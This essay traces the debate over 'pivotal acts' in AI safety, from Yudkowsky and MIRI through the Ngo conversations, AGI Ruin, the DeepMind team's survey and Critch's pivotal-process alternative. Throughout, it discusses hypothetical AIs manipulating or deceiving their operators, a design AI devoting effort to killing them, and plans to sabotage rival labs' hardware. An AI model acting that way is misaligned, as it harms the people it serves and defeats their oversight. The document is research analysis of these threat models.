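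Three cases of raising human intelligence show how strict the definition is. An expensive treatment that added five IQ points, but did not work reliably on people who are already very clever, would not be astronomically significant. A gene therapy that raised everyone's IQ to at least 120 would be borderline. An enhancement that made the best people much smarter than anyone has ever been might be pivotal. The gene therapy would do far more for ordinary people, but solving alignment probably depends on the ability of the best researchers.

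A world government that closely monitored dangerous technologies would also be a borderline case. Curing cancer, proving the Riemann hypothesis or making a billion dollars on the stock market would not be significant in this sense.

### Dealing until the first ace

Some people argue that companies will build voice assistants instead of AGI because consumers want them. Yudkowsky replies that a voice assistant does not stop anyone from building an AGI afterwards. He compares AI development to dealing from a shuffled deck in which the aces are superintelligences and the other cards are lesser AIs. The game ends well if the first ace is red and badly if it is black. An earlier version of the comparison appears in the 2006 chapter, as an objection to building AIs with a fixed limit on their abilities. If the limited AIs cannot stop unlimited ones, the dealing continues.

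With R red aces and B black ones, the chance that the first ace is red is

R / (R + B).

The number of other cards affects how long people wait for the first ace, but not the chance that it is red. If a deck has one red ace, nine black aces and 209 other cards, and somebody deals one card a year, the first ace comes after an average of (219 + 1)/(10 + 1) = 20 years and has a 10% chance of being red.

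| Change to the game | Average wait for the first ace | Chance that it is red |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 years | 10% |
| Somebody adds 209 more cards that are not aces | 39 years | 10% |
| The dealer works at half speed | 40 years | 10% |
| Research raises the red share of the aces by half a percentage point a year | 20 years | about 20% |
| Research does the same, and the dealer works at half speed | 40 years | about 30% |
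| A special card, dealt at the start, makes nine of the ten aces red | about 20 years | 90% |

Slower dealing improves the odds only if the red share rises in the meantime. Dealing 1% more slowly adds about ten weeks, which improves the odds by a tenth of a percentage point if research is raising the red share. Even if it isn't, the delay gives everyone alive a little more time before a black ace.

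The special card in the last row is a pivotal act, and the fifty uploaded researchers are meant to have this kind of effect. It has to come early. If it lies somewhere in the deck at random, it is equally likely to take any place in the order of the eleven cards that matter, so the chance that it comes before all ten aces is one in eleven. The overall chance of a red ace is then

(1/11) × 90% + (10/11) × 10% = about 17%.

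A card that might raise the odds to 90% is therefore worth much less to a group that cannot arrange to draw it first.

The deck can also contain a joker that prevents anyone from ever drawing an ace. Arbital classes this card as astronomically significant but not necessarily good. Humanity would avoid the black aces, which stand for disastrous outcomes, but would also lose the red aces, which stand for very good ones. Bostrom might count that result as permanent stagnation.

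All of this assumes that the first ace ends the game, which corresponds to the third of Yudkowsky's four cases, where the first AI past the threshold can destroy humanity or protect it. If no single AI could do either, many aces would be drawn, and the proportion of red aces would matter more than the colour of the first.

### Whether the definition works

An act's effects a billion years from now can only be predicted. Taken literally, the test of whether an act has such effects would also be too easy to pass. A late bus might pass it by keeping two people from meeting whose great-grandchild would have built the first safe AGI. Yudkowsky excludes such cases by requiring a series of direct effects that leads to a large change in how much of the future's possible value people achieve. In practice, one asks whether the act would greatly change the odds that the first superintelligence turns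 out well. People who doubt that a single superintelligence will decide everything will answer differently. They might consider a safety law in the largest economies the most important event of the century, although by Yudkowsky's standards it could be just one of many contributions.

The judge is also likely to have a stake in the answer. The guard is meant to stop grant applicants from exaggerating the importance of modest work, but people with grand plans can exaggerate too. A group that wants to take control of the world's computers can call its plan a pivotal act, and outsiders will find that claim as hard to check as the argument about lorries. Even people who agree on what an act would do may disagree about whether the result would be a rescue or a permanent dictatorship.

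Small gains are a harder problem for the definition. A gain of one percentage point is not pivotal, but forty of them could raise the chance of a red ace from 50% to 90%. If the definition made everyone look down on such gains, nobody would make the forty. The definition is also not a guide to which projects to support. A project with a 1% chance of raising the probability from 10% to 90% adds 0.8 percentage points on average, so someone who goes by expected value should prefer a certain gain of one point at the same cost.

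Yudkowsky accepts that nobody would need the word if people could reliably quantify each project's effect. They usually cannot, so it makes sense to look first for acts that would change the whole situation, though he still calls a one-point gain highly desirable. The word is therefore a reasonable guide to where to search, but it would be a mistake to use it to reject a small improvement backed by good evidence.

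A search for acts that decide between winning and losing could also miss projects that improve a future humanity was going to have anyway. If Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* is right, some of these projects may be worth as much as reducing existential risk.

Guarding a term's definition also works only if people know the definition is guarded. According to the forum post *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*, its author began to hear "pivotal act" only in 2020, and most people seem to have picked up its meaning from context without reading the Arbital page.

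### An AI for a limited task

An AI that can do nothing pivotal is easy to make safe. Yudkowsky's examples are Google Maps and a rock with "2 + 2 = 4" painted on it. The hard part is finding a pivotal act that an AI could perform without many other dangerous abilities, so that the AI would be much safer to build than one that could do anything.

His main proposal is a task-directed AGI, which carries out a series of limited orders from people. Bostrom calls such a system a genie, and contrasts it with a sovereign, which pursues long-term goals on its own initiative. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* lists several reasons why a genie might be easier to make safe. It can ask its users what they mean before and during a task. Its makers can try to limit its power to what the task requires, whereas a sovereign would presumably improve itself as far as it could. The makers also have less to explain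 to a genie. Telling an AI to cure cancer without killing the patients or causing other harm is difficult, but probably easier than describing everything people value.

An order is limited in scope only if the AI has no reason to keep working once it has done enough. Arbital's *Task (AI goal)* illustrates this with an enchanted broomstick. Suppose its goal is to maximize the probability that a cauldron is full. One trip to the well may make this 99% likely, but more water would make it 99.9% likely, and flooding the workshop would do better still. If the goal is only to make it at least 95% likely, the broomstick can stop after the first trip. But every part of the system has to be limited in the same way, because a component that tried to improve its use of memory as far as possible would bring back the original problem.

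The obvious disadvantage of a genie is what Arbital calls moral hazard. Its owners face temptation every time they give it an order, whereas the makers of a sovereign face temptation mainly while they are building it, since afterwards it acts without them.

In the comments on the page, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano doubted that a genie would be much safer. He imagined a modified genie that consults a person only occasionally and otherwise acts on its predictions of what the person would have said. He argued that it would fail catastrophically only if the original genie would have done so too, or if its predictions were wrong. Wrong predictions would mostly cause harmless mistakes, because no sensible prediction of a person's orders includes an order to kill that person. The original genie would also become impractical, because if each decision requires ten smaller ones, somebody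 has to answer a thousand questions after three levels.

Yudkowsky replied that predicting people well enough is much harder than doing a simple job cautiously. A genie can make a burrito with few side effects, and report any large ones in advance, without knowing what people would think of the long-term effects of burritos made by AI. He also feared that a powerful system would search for a proposal that its user would approve by mistake, and even a perfect prediction of the user's answer would not prevent that. He thought a sovereign would probably be a lot harder to build than a genie, though he allowed that most of the difficulty might lie in getting an AI to do anything one specifies, which both would require. He wrote that choosing a genie might reduce the problem from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult".

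Yudkowsky proposed a rule of minimality for choosing among possible tasks, under which the first AGI should carry out the least dangerous plan that will stop the next ones from destroying the world. He measured the danger by the kind of thinking the plan requires of the AI. By this measure, building microscopic machines that disable computers might be safer than persuading every government to sign a treaty, though the treaty sounds gentler. An AI that could persuade every government would need a detailed understanding of people and how to influence them, which it could also use on its operators, but an AI could design the machines while knowing very little about people. The rule also applies to thinking within the system. If some ways of thinking are dangerous but necessary, such as searching for a plan across every field at once, the AI should use them as rarely as possible and only where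 its operators can see.

The rule doesn't cover a plan's effects outside the AI. A plan that is easy for the AI might still start a war, and Yudkowsky's own description of an act that prevents hostile superintelligences requires any collateral damage to be acceptable.

### MIRI's account of success

By 2017, MIRI's senior staff had come to expect AGI sooner than before, partly because the program AlphaGo had beaten the world's best players of the board game Go without requiring any large new idea. MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) still put a medium to high probability on AGI arriving after 2035. But the sooner AGI arrived, the more likely it seemed that existing developers would build it.

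At the end of the year, MIRI (2017) started from a good long-term outcome and reasoned backwards, asking at each step what would most likely have led to it:

1. Humanity works out what the best possible future is and brings it about.
2. Before that, it has a stable period in which to gain the necessary knowledge and judgement.
3. Before the stable period, somebody ends the acute risk period.
4. They do this with a new technology that reduces the risk.
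5. A task-directed AGI does the science and engineering needed to develop that technology.
6. The AGI is a "minimal aligned AGI", with only the abilities it needs for the job.
7. The project that builds it is well run, is far enough ahead of its rivals to spend time on safety, and understands in detail how the system solves problems.
8. Before all this, leading researchers have deliberately chosen kinds of AGI that are easy to understand and align.

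The second and third steps separate survival from the choice of a final goal. MIRI expected people to make catastrophic mistakes if they made irreversible decisions about the long-term future under time pressure. The first AGI should therefore remove that pressure and leave those decisions for later. This is much more modest than asking a sovereign to bring about the best possible future. But the protection must last until people are ready to decide, and the eight steps do not specify who would maintain it.

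Under the seventh step, the project would need strict security, secrecy about its research and a commitment to the common good. Its managers would have to let the technical staff delete the code or abandon the project if necessary. MIRI believed that no existing project met all the conditions.

*Two clarifications about “Strategic Background”* explained that MIRI was working on the eighth step of the list, in the hope of helping developers choose better designs, and was not trying to develop AGI itself. Many readers would naturally take the whole list for MIRI's own programme, since its founders had created the organisation in 2000 to build a friendly AI. The list described what would surprise MIRI least if the world turned out well, which is different from predicting success. If the chance of a good outcome is 10%, and this path accounts for six of those ten percentage points, then it is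 the most likely way to succeed but still has only a 6% chance of happening. MIRI also thought some of the other paths likely enough to deserve resources.

The same post corrected readers who had taken "minimal aligned AGI" to mean "minimally aligned AGI", a system switched on after as little safety work as possible. MIRI wanted developers to put as much effort into safety as they could and also to leave out every ability the system did not need, because each additional ability has to be aligned and can go wrong. A reader asked whether developers could run a system with a known flaw if they kept it too weak for the flaw to matter. The reply was that anyone who had to rely on this would be in serious trouble. A well-designed system should fail safely even if it turns out much more intelligent than its makers intended, and it should not search for dangerous solutions, even if it lacks the hardware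 to find them.

MIRI had promised to explain its view of the strategic situation in more detail. When another reader later asked about the promised explanation, the answer was that some of the subject was sensitive and that staff had repeatedly failed to find wording they were comfortable publishing.

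## 2021 to 2022: the argument that only a powerful act will do

In late 2021 MIRI published a series of almost unedited chat logs in which Yudkowsky and his colleagues argued about AGI with researchers from other groups. Outsiders could now read much of the explanation that MIRI's staff had been unable to put into words since 2017. Pivotal acts came up within minutes, and the term soon spread well beyond MIRI.

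### A word for winning

On 16 November 2021, the day after the first conversation with the researcher Richard Ngo appeared, Rob Bensinger of MIRI edited the Arbital page so that "pivotal" covered only good events. He found the older usage, which covered both good and bad events, confusing. Destroying the world seemed to him far easier than saving it, so his view of how hard pivotal acts tend to be would depend on whether destroying it counted. He also rarely needed a word for both kinds of event.

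Yudkowsky had suggested "pivotal achievement" for the good events, but few people used it, and the bad ones would still be called "pivotal". With his agreement, Bensinger kept "pivotal act" for the good events, used "existential catastrophe" for the bad ones, and introduced "astronomically significant event" for both.

In conversation, researchers usually used "pivotal act" more narrowly than Arbital did, to mean an act that ends the acute risk period. Copying fifty researchers onto fast computers counts as pivotal under Arbital's definition, but it does not stop anyone from building an AGI, so in the narrower sense it is only a step towards a pivotal act.

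The edit also made success part of the term's meaning. If a group attempts a pivotal act and causes a disaster instead, it has not performed a pivotal act. Anyone who calls a plan a pivotal act is therefore claiming that it will work, and needs evidence for that.

People kept using the term for mere delays, as Raymond Arnold complained in June 2022 in *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific*. According to a reply to his post, a six-year delay qualifies if somebody has a second plan that will succeed as long as humanity survives for six years after the first AGI. Otherwise, the group causing the delay must be able to extend it for as long as it needs. Yudkowsky's examples are of the second kind, so they don't depend on researchers making a discovery on schedule. Arnold answered that the people he had in mind had no second plan, and that some seemed surprised to hear they needed one.

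Several readers blamed the term itself. "Pivotal" and "act" are ordinary words that people think they understand, so one reader proposed "gigayear benefit", which nobody would borrow by accident. Another stopped reading the Arbital page because it called stretching the term a discourtesy, although hardly anyone had heard of the rule. This reader also suspected that the "researchers" whose usage the page reports were half a dozen people talking in MIRI's office. People can also read the term too narrowly. Mayer (2023), in *Pivotal Acts might Not be What You Think they are*, complained that many take it to mean using an AGI to take over the world.

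### Ngo's candidates and Yudkowsky's answers

Ngo and Yudkowsky first talked in September 2021, with MIRI's Nate Soares moderating. Yudkowsky expected that, even if many social problems had gone well, only a few groups would have AGI for the first three months to two years. After that, too many people would have a program that would destroy the world when somebody turned up its intelligence. One of the first groups would therefore have to use its AGI to prevent this. He added that if people could prevent it without a superintelligence, they could already do so now.

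Ngo was more hopeful, partly because he expected AIs to do most of the work of aligning later AIs. He proposed three things that a moderately capable AI might make possible:

| Ngo's proposal | Yudkowsky's answer |
|---|---|
| Make progress on alignment faster than people can | The AI would have to write AI code and understand human psychology in great detail, and both are more dangerous than designing microscopic machines |
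| Monitor every AGI project, so that the United States and China can work together without fearing that the other is racing in secret | Governments would not accept strict enough monitoring, and anything they did accept would fail once the knowledge spread |
| Produce arguments, demonstrations or proofs that frighten leaders into restricting progress | This is superhuman manipulation, which is about the worst ability to try to align |

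Yudkowsky's answer to the third proposal is too quick. A laboratory that shows officials a model deceiving its makers is giving them evidence, which is different from having an AI manipulate a president into something. Such a demonstration needs a persuasive AI only if officials would ignore the plain facts. Yudkowsky may believe they would, but that is a judgement about politics, which the two men agreed to leave aside. Ngo thought some of their disagreement came from their views on politics.

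The first proposal depends on how long the lead lasts. An AI that made alignment research ten times as fast would give its owners two and a half years of progress in three months, or twenty years of progress in two years. Either might be enough if alignment is moderately hard, but not if it requires a century of progress.

Most of the conversation concerned whether an AI can be brilliant without being dangerous. Ngo argued that people seek power because evolution rewarded it, whereas evolution hardly selected human brains for science. An AI trained only to answer questions might understand the world better than any person and still have little ambition or sense of itself. It might analyse an experiment well over a few hours but lose track of what it was doing after a week.

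Yudkowsky replied that hard problems have too much in common. A system that learns to drive red cars can also drive blue ones, even if it has never seen one, because driving doesn't depend on the paint. Similarly, he thought the first trained AI that could do some difficult piece of engineering would probably also be good at outwitting people. He allowed that developers might build one that never learns about people, but they would have to work at it, and somebody else might build the easier and more dangerous kind first.

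Ngo and Yudkowsky came closest to agreeing on mathematics. Yudkowsky said that if a computer-checkable proof of one theorem would save the world, he would immediately make finding it the main line of research. A program might find the proof by combining a vast memory for patterns with a vast search, without understanding anything else. Science is harder to separate from the rest of thought, because a scientist forms hypotheses about the real world and plans experiments to test them. Analysing data from a particle collider that the AI neither built nor ran would fall in between. But Yudkowsky knew of no pivotal act that used only these safer abilities. In a later exchange in *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, the two discussed which achievements might come before the end of the world. Yudkowsky was willing to include a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but not the design of microscopic machines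 that protein-based factories could build, because he saw a route to a pivotal act from the machines but not from the proof.

Ngo then imagined an AI that writes plans for hypothetical situations and leaves people to carry them out. Yudkowsky thought this might be somewhat safer, but said that somebody could present the real situation to it as a hypothetical. He also thought the plan itself would be dangerous. A plan worth having must do something people could not have thought of, so the AI must have worked out how to steer many complicated things, including people, towards one result. Ngo suggested that training might produce an AI that spends 99% of its effort on the problem and 1% on manipulating the people who will carry out the plan. Yudkowsky answered that if an AI that designs microscopic machines spent 1% of its time on how to kill its operators, that would be lethal.

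*Late 2021 MIRI conversations*, a wiki summary, reduces most of this to two disagreements, over whether an AI that is not frightening can end the acute risk period and whether people will have a long time to study such AIs before frightening ones arrive. Yudkowsky expected less than five years between AGI of roughly human ability and AGI that could destroy the world. Ngo objected that the idea of a pivotal act "builds in doom by default", but he accepted it for the sake of discussion and admitted that he had no particular act ready to defend.

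In October, Ngo and Yudkowsky again discussed how suddenly AI would begin to matter. Ngo argued that people will do whatever an AI cannot yet do, so its effects should grow smoothly. Yudkowsky agreed about the early stages, when people still do most of an industry's work and AI does one thing well. He expected the great changes to come only when AI no longer needs people to do the rest.

### The argument in *AGI Ruin*

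Yudkowsky set out his case more systematically in *AGI Ruin* in June 2022. Points 4 to 9 and 11 of his list contain an argument that no weak pivotal act exists, meaning one that an AI too weak to be dangerous could carry out. As a series of premises, it runs:

1. The world cannot simply decide not to build AGI. If the large developers all hold back, smaller ones will catch up (point 4).
2. A group that builds only a weak and safe system does not stop anyone else from building a dangerous one (point 5).
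3. Therefore, while few groups have AGI, one of them must use it for a task large enough to prevent the others from destroying the world (point 6).
4. People cannot do this task without AGI, or somebody could do it today (point 7).
5. An AI that can do it for them is too powerful to be safe merely through weakness (point 7).
6. Developers cannot give an AI the abilities they want without also giving it abilities they do not want (point 8).
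7. They cannot teach it the task through millions of cheap and harmless attempts (point 11).
8. Therefore any AI that carries out a pivotal act could also kill everyone, and only its design prevents it from doing so (point 9).

Yudkowsky compares such an AI to the core of a nuclear reactor, which melts down unless its operators actively keep it safe. The argument has two parts, that humanity needs a pivotal act and that every pivotal act needs a dangerous AI, and a person can accept either without the other.

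MIRI's edition of the essay has "pivotal use" in points 6 and 7, where Andrew Critch's *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* quotes "pivotal weak acts". Critch feared that readers might take the passage as a plan for developers to follow. "Use" makes it a little clearer that Yudkowsky is asking what an aligned AGI would have to be capable of. Point 11 of MIRI's edition still has "pivotal act".

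### Burning the processors

Yudkowsky uses "burn all GPUs" to mean destroying every graphics processor. In his conversation with Ngo, he imagined self-copying microscopic machines that spread through the open air and melt every GPU they find.

He thought it was a poor choice of pivotal act. The machines would have to find their targets throughout a complicated world, so their makers would have to get many details right. He had another act in mind that would be easier to align, but he did not name it, because every act he considered powerful enough lay outside the Overton window, the range of ideas that people can propose in public without being dismissed. The example of the processors let him discuss how much power is necessary and how shocking any adequate act would be, and he could truthfully tell critics that he was not proposing it.

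That reply works only because the example slightly overestimates how powerful an act is needed to save the world. If no less powerful act would do, burning the processors would be the right thing to do, and Yudkowsky could not deny recommending it. The estimate also cannot be far too high, or researchers could learn nothing from it about the AI they need.

Yudkowsky uses the example mainly to test alignment proposals. He thinks a researcher with a new method should ask whether it would align a system that could shut down all the world's graphics processors. In his view, many clever proposals fail this test immediately, either because the system would be too weak to do this or because the method would not make such a powerful system safe. He mocks one failing plan, in which people release GPT-4 on Twitter to improve public debate with scientifically literate arguments. This might be a good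 thing, but it would not stop a careless laboratory six months later.

The test is only as reliable as the estimate of how much power is needed to end the danger. If people could end it with much less, the test would make researchers discard methods that were good enough. Outsiders cannot check the estimate properly because Yudkowsky has not disclosed the act he actually had in mind.

### What eight people at DeepMind thought

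Later in 2022, eight members of the alignment team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, gave their opinions on every point in the essay. They spoke for themselves, not for DeepMind. *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* reports their ratings and comments without names. It lists the ratings on each point in order from "agree" to "disagree", so readers can't trace one person's answers from point to point.

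The report acknowledges two weaknesses in its method. Some people rated Yudkowsky's own text, while others rated summaries of one or two sentences. People also often agreed with a statement but not with how much danger it implied, and chose a middle rating. Separate scores for the statement and the implied danger would have been clearer.

The middle column below shows the team's overall reaction. Fewer than eight people commented on each point, so the comments in the last column are better evidence of the team's reasons than of its votes.

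| Point | Overall reaction | Views in the comments |
|---|---|---|
| 4. The world cannot just decide not to build AGI | Divided | Three unclear, one mostly disagrees |
| 5. Building a very weak system is not enough | Divided | Two agree, three disagree |
| 6. Somebody must carry out a pivotal act | Among the points with most disagreement | One mostly agrees, two unclear, two disagree |
| 7. No weak pivotal act exists | Divided | Three agree with conditions, one disagrees |
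| 9. A pivotal act requires running an AI that could kill everyone | Divided | Two agree with conditions, one mostly disagrees, one disagrees |

Most of those who agreed with points 7 and 9 did so conditionally. Some agreed if "pivotal act" meant a single powerful move that changes the whole situation, or if the aim was to prevent any other AGI from ever existing. They could accept Yudkowsky's claim that such a move would need a dangerous AI and still deny that anyone has to make it.

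### Whether anyone needs a pivotal act

The team agreed that somebody must end the acute risk period but rejected the assumption that a small number of people will do so through "a discrete unilateral action". One member thought a strategy that people could understand and that unfolded at an ordinary human pace would probably be enough. Another thought an act was necessary but that people could carry it out without an AGI.

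Yudkowsky imagines a tiny group responsible for saving everybody else. One commenter instead expected a tiny group to want a tremendously ambitious AGI, while most of the world would prefer more limited systems and the wealth they bring. On this view, an AGI would be more useful for explaining the danger, improving regulation and helping people enforce restrictions than for any pivotal act.

This depends on whether the world can hold back for long enough. Yudkowsky says it can't, and members of the team were unsure. One thought that Western laboratories could feasibly cooperate, and that this might be enough to end the danger or at least buy time, especially if AGI was near. Another pointed out that governments do extreme things in extreme circumstances.

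In a reply to *AGI Ruin* later in June 2022, Paul Christiano argued that it was a mistake to search for a single decisive act. In his view, aligned AIs can shorten the dangerous period by speeding up alignment research, producing convincing demonstrations of what a misaligned AI might do, and using up what he called "free energy", the opportunities that a misaligned AI would otherwise exploit to grow explosively. For example, if aligned AIs have already repaired the weaknesses in most computer systems and taken the most profitable kinds of work, a new misaligned AI can steal and earn less. Together, these effects can greatly reduce the risk even if none of them is decisive.

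Suppose the risk is 50%, and twenty measures each remove a tenth of the remaining risk. Together they reduce it to 50% × 0.9^20, or about 6%. No single measure lowers the risk by more than five percentage points, so none is pivotal by Arbital's standard.

But suppose that 20 of the 50 percentage points come from developers whom none of the measures would reach. The twenty measures then leave a risk of about 24%, and no number of similar ones can bring it below 20%. Yudkowsky thinks that nearly all the risk comes from such developers, because one group that ignores everybody else's good practice is enough to kill everyone. Christiano's answer works best if aligned AIs can limit what such a group's AGI does once it is running.

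The two men disagreed largely because their forecasts differed. According to the summaries of their debates that MIRI published, Christiano expected developers to improve existing systems steadily over decades, with gradual and predictable effects on the world. In that case, aligned AIs would have time to use up the opportunities before a very powerful misaligned one appeared. Yudkowsky expected the decisive advance to come as a surprise and to lead very quickly to an AI that could save or destroy the world.

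A similar argument broke out under Arnold's post. One reader wanted people to stop using the term, arguing that it encourages them to look for heroic deeds. The reader gave the example of a nuclear power station, which engineers make safe by adding many layers of protection so that no single failure spreads. Heroic firefighters might prevent a meltdown, but most of the station's safety comes from those layers. The reader also challenged people to name a pivotal act from the past three billion years.

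Bensinger replied that AGI is new, so the rarity of decisive acts in the past proves little. He thought general rules about complex systems ignore nearly everything people know about this particular case. His reply answers the historical objection better than it answers the comparison with a power station, which is about how safety usually works and does not assume that AGI resembles anything earlier. Arnold took a position between them. He was not certain that humanity needs one decisive act, but he thought many helpful-sounding plans would fail to end the danger even if people carried out all of them.

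### Whether a weak one could exist

Yudkowsky infers that a pivotal act needs a very capable AI because nobody can carry one out today. But people may also fail to act because they do not want to. Governments could already inspect chip factories and large data centres much more closely than they do, and they might decide to after a serious accident. *AGI Ruin* rules this out by assuming that the rivals resist and are about as capable as the group that wants to stop them. This is roughly true of two companies and may be true of two great powers, but it is not true of a company and the state that regulates it.

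An AI can also do something beyond human ability without being dangerous in general. DeepMind's program AlphaFold 2 predicts protein shapes far better than people can, and nobody fears that it will take over. In a discussion of this case with Ngo, Yudkowsky said that people could perhaps safely use a later AlphaFold to design microscopic machines if that were the same kind of problem as predicting protein shapes. He believed that it was not, because the designer would have to search for ways to reach a complicated goal. Still, he counted a narrow AI that could design the machines without ever learning about people among the more plausible miracles he could name in advance. The claim that no weak pivotal act exists therefore depends on facts about particular engineering problems, which nobody had settled.

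He also points out that people have looked for weak pivotal acts and found none. This is some evidence that none exist, but few people searched, and the AIs whose possible actions they were considering did not exist yet.

The DeepMind team mostly accepted that useful abilities bring dangerous ones with them. But an AI can have an ability without using it, just as someone who can drive blue cars may always refuse to. Yudkowsky himself hopes for an AI that could kill everyone and does not. The premise therefore shows that developers need to control what an AI tries to do, but it doesn't show how hard that is.

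Yudkowsky again uses the example of burning all the processors to argue that a developer can't train an AI for such an act through a thousand failed attempts, because people would notice the first. The developer must train the AI on something cheaper and safer, then trust it to behave well at a task it has never attempted. One member of the DeepMind team mostly disagreed that this was hopeless, suggesting that developers might combine debate, in which AIs argue before a human judge, with techniques for examining what happens inside them. If this worked, people could check an AI's proposal before trying it on the world. Yudkowsky denies that people can check any proposal powerful enough to save the world, while some of the team thought that checking an answer is generally easier than finding it.

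When the survey's organiser looked back on these disagreements more than a year later, nobody had repeated the survey at DeepMind or, as far as the organiser knew, anywhere else. The organiser guessed that the team's answers would be much the same, perhaps with slightly more disagreement. The organiser had become more optimistic about global cooperation after many people publicly acknowledged the risks during the past year. So far, AIs had also become useful for alignment before becoming good at deception. For example, they could already write tests for other models and criticise their work. Large language models seemed surprisingly little inclined to pursue goals, given how capable they were.

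All of this favours Ngo's side, but it describes the models of the time, and the organiser warned that deception might yet catch up.

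## 2022: objections to planning a pivotal act, and the pivotal process

Yudkowsky and his critics argued mainly about whether humanity needs a pivotal act and how dangerous an AI it would take. In an April 2022 forum post, *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*, the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch argued that planning such an act can do harm in the years before there is an AGI to use, while the planners are hiring staff, dealing with other companies and keeping a team together.

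Critch objected to one kind of act, in which a developer uses its AGI to shut down every other AGI project by force. He counted a method as force even if it injured nobody, provided it violated other people's property or the norms of public communication. A developer might hack into its competitors' computers and destroy their data, send tiny robots to wreck their hardware, or flood the media with generated campaigns against them. It might also demonstrate one of these weapons and then bargain. The forum user quila later replied in *quila's shortform* that a pivotal act need not involve shutting down anyone's laboratory. The fifty copied researchers are an example, but this does not answer Critch's objection to acts that do involve a shutdown.

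### What the intention does

A team that means to attack its competitors needs members who can at least tolerate a hostile attitude to the rest of the world. Critch expected such people to distrust other institutions, which would then avoid working with them. He also expected distrust inside the team as it grew, because its members would no longer all know one another, some would leave for other companies, and a new recruit with ordinary opinions might look like somebody who would betray the plan. If the team obtains a powerful technology, its members will feel pressure to use it quickly, before a competitor can stop them or prepare a defence.

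Competitors will probably hear of the plan, if only from former employees. They then have reason to race, because the winner will control the future and can impose its own theory of how to make AI safe. They also have reason to fear that a raid on their hardware could go wrong and hurt them. Critch thought both motives would make everybody more desperate and more willing to take risks.

The earlier example of ten developers with a 10% risk each, who leave the world a 35% chance of surviving, can illustrate his argument. Suppose they build their AGIs one after another, the first plans to stop the other nine, and a failed attempt does no damage of its own. The table gives the world's chance of survival if the plan also makes every developer, including the first, more reckless.

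| Each developer's risk once the plan is known | Plan has a 10% chance of working | Plan has a 50% chance of working |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (no change) | 40% | 62% |
| 12% | 34% | 58% |
| 20% | 18% | 45% |
| 32% | 9% | 35% |

A plan that will probably fail is worse than no plan if it raises each developer's risk from 10% to 12%, but a plan with an even chance of success is worthwhile unless it more than triples that risk. Critch's objection is therefore strongest against plans that are unlikely to succeed, which is how many supporters of pivotal acts regard their own plans.

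He offered no example of a laboratory that had suffered in these ways, and he noted with relief that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic did not seem to believe in pivotal acts. The harms he described are predictions, though quite ordinary ones about how people behave when they feel threatened. One reader complained that the post would make matters worse by drawing outsiders' attention to "intentions" that sounded evil, even though the people concerned wanted to prevent extinction.

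### From danger to force

Critch had heard dozens of people make the same argument for forcible shutdown. Some were joking, or seemed to be, but he had met at least a dozen who meant it. In outline, it runs:

1. AGI could cause human extinction unless its makers align it very carefully.
2. If the first group to build an AGI builds a safe one but allows other projects to continue, one of those will probably build an unsafe AGI that kills everyone.
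3. Therefore the first group should use its AGI to destroy the other groups' hardware.

He accepted the first two statements, except that he wanted the second to say "the world allows" instead of "the group allows". He argued that the conclusion does not follow, because the group need not do everything itself. Long before it has an AGI, it will probably develop abilities that surprise people. It can show these to influential outsiders who had not believed in the danger, and those outsiders can help bring in regulation.

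Critch thought humanity should develop ways to destroy hardware in an emergency, such as electromagnetic pulse devices that disable electronics and can be deployed quickly and widely. People could use them if an AGI escaped onto the internet or an irresponsible country was building one unsafely, and they would do less damage than explosives. But he did not want AGI developers to plan to build these weapons. He thought attacking other people's property was already dangerous, and that giving the job to an AGI would add to the danger because it might be deceiving its makers. He also thought a company with such a plan would frighten its competitors in a way that a public emergency service might not.

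Several readers thought Critch had misdiagnosed the disagreement. According to one comment on *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*, nearly everybody who talks about pivotal acts imagines a world like the present one, where most organisations are not worried about extinction. Telling them that the job belongs to the United Nations does no good if nobody can persuade it to act. "Humanity should do X", the reader wrote, "is not a plan." In this view, people who reach the third step are relying on an unstated premise, that no amount of evidence will move governments in time, rather than making a logical mistake.

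The argument is valid with that premise, so its soundness depends on whether the premise is true. Another reader said that the less technical ability a plan has behind it, the more political ability it needs, and vice versa. Somebody who could build a perfectly aligned superintelligence in a basement would need no political support, and somebody who already ruled the world would need no superintelligence, but any realistic plan needs some of both abilities. The reader added that a shock such as a pandemic can change officials' priorities, even though it doesn't make them cleverer, and that people who have prepared can then achieve a great deal. Critch welcomed this comment and said the debate had been framed as a choice between two extremes.

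Trying persuasion first puts less at risk, which favours it unless AGI is so close that there is no time. A company that shows officials its evidence and fails to convince them has lost some time and perhaps some secrecy. Preparing sabotage first may make officials distrust the company, even if it later decides it needs them.

One reader questioned the second step of the argument, which Critch had accepted. A safe AGI might protect people without stopping anyone from building another. It could develop vaccines against engineered diseases, threaten to shut down any AI that attacked people, and help rivals reach agreements. Since it would come first, it could also keep growing faster than the rest. The reader conceded that this argument has a large gap, because safety takes time and money, so less careful projects may overtake the safe one.

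### An immune system for the internet

In June 2022 Critch followed his criticism with an alternative in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*. He still thought humanity needed to change course, but wanted many people and institutions to bring about the change in many steps. He called the change itself a pivotal outcome. It results from a pivotal act if one institution imposes it, and from a pivotal process if several states and companies each bring about part of it.

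His example was an "AI immune system", in which the whole internet, including satellites and household devices, becomes much more secure. A network of emitters in many countries uses electromagnetic pulses to disable any equipment that appears to be running a rogue AI. One company might design the emitters, another build them, and each government install them on its own territory. Critch admitted that the example needed far more detail before anyone could say whether it would make the world safe. He asked readers to assume it would, because his subject was how people could bring such a thing about.

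He accepted Yudkowsky's claim in *AGI Ruin* that no weak pivotal act exists, but drew nearly the opposite lesson from it. If one actor can save the world only with an enormously dangerous AI, that is a reason not to rely on one actor. He expected a pivotal process to be safer because it does not change the whole world at once, and easier in some ways, although it requires people to solve many coordination problems. Nobody would keep raising the alarm about a group planning to transform the world without permission, and no laboratory would have to recruit people willing to act like villains. He pointed out that an employee who will break the law and cross borders for the greater good may one day decide that it requires stealing the company's AGI.

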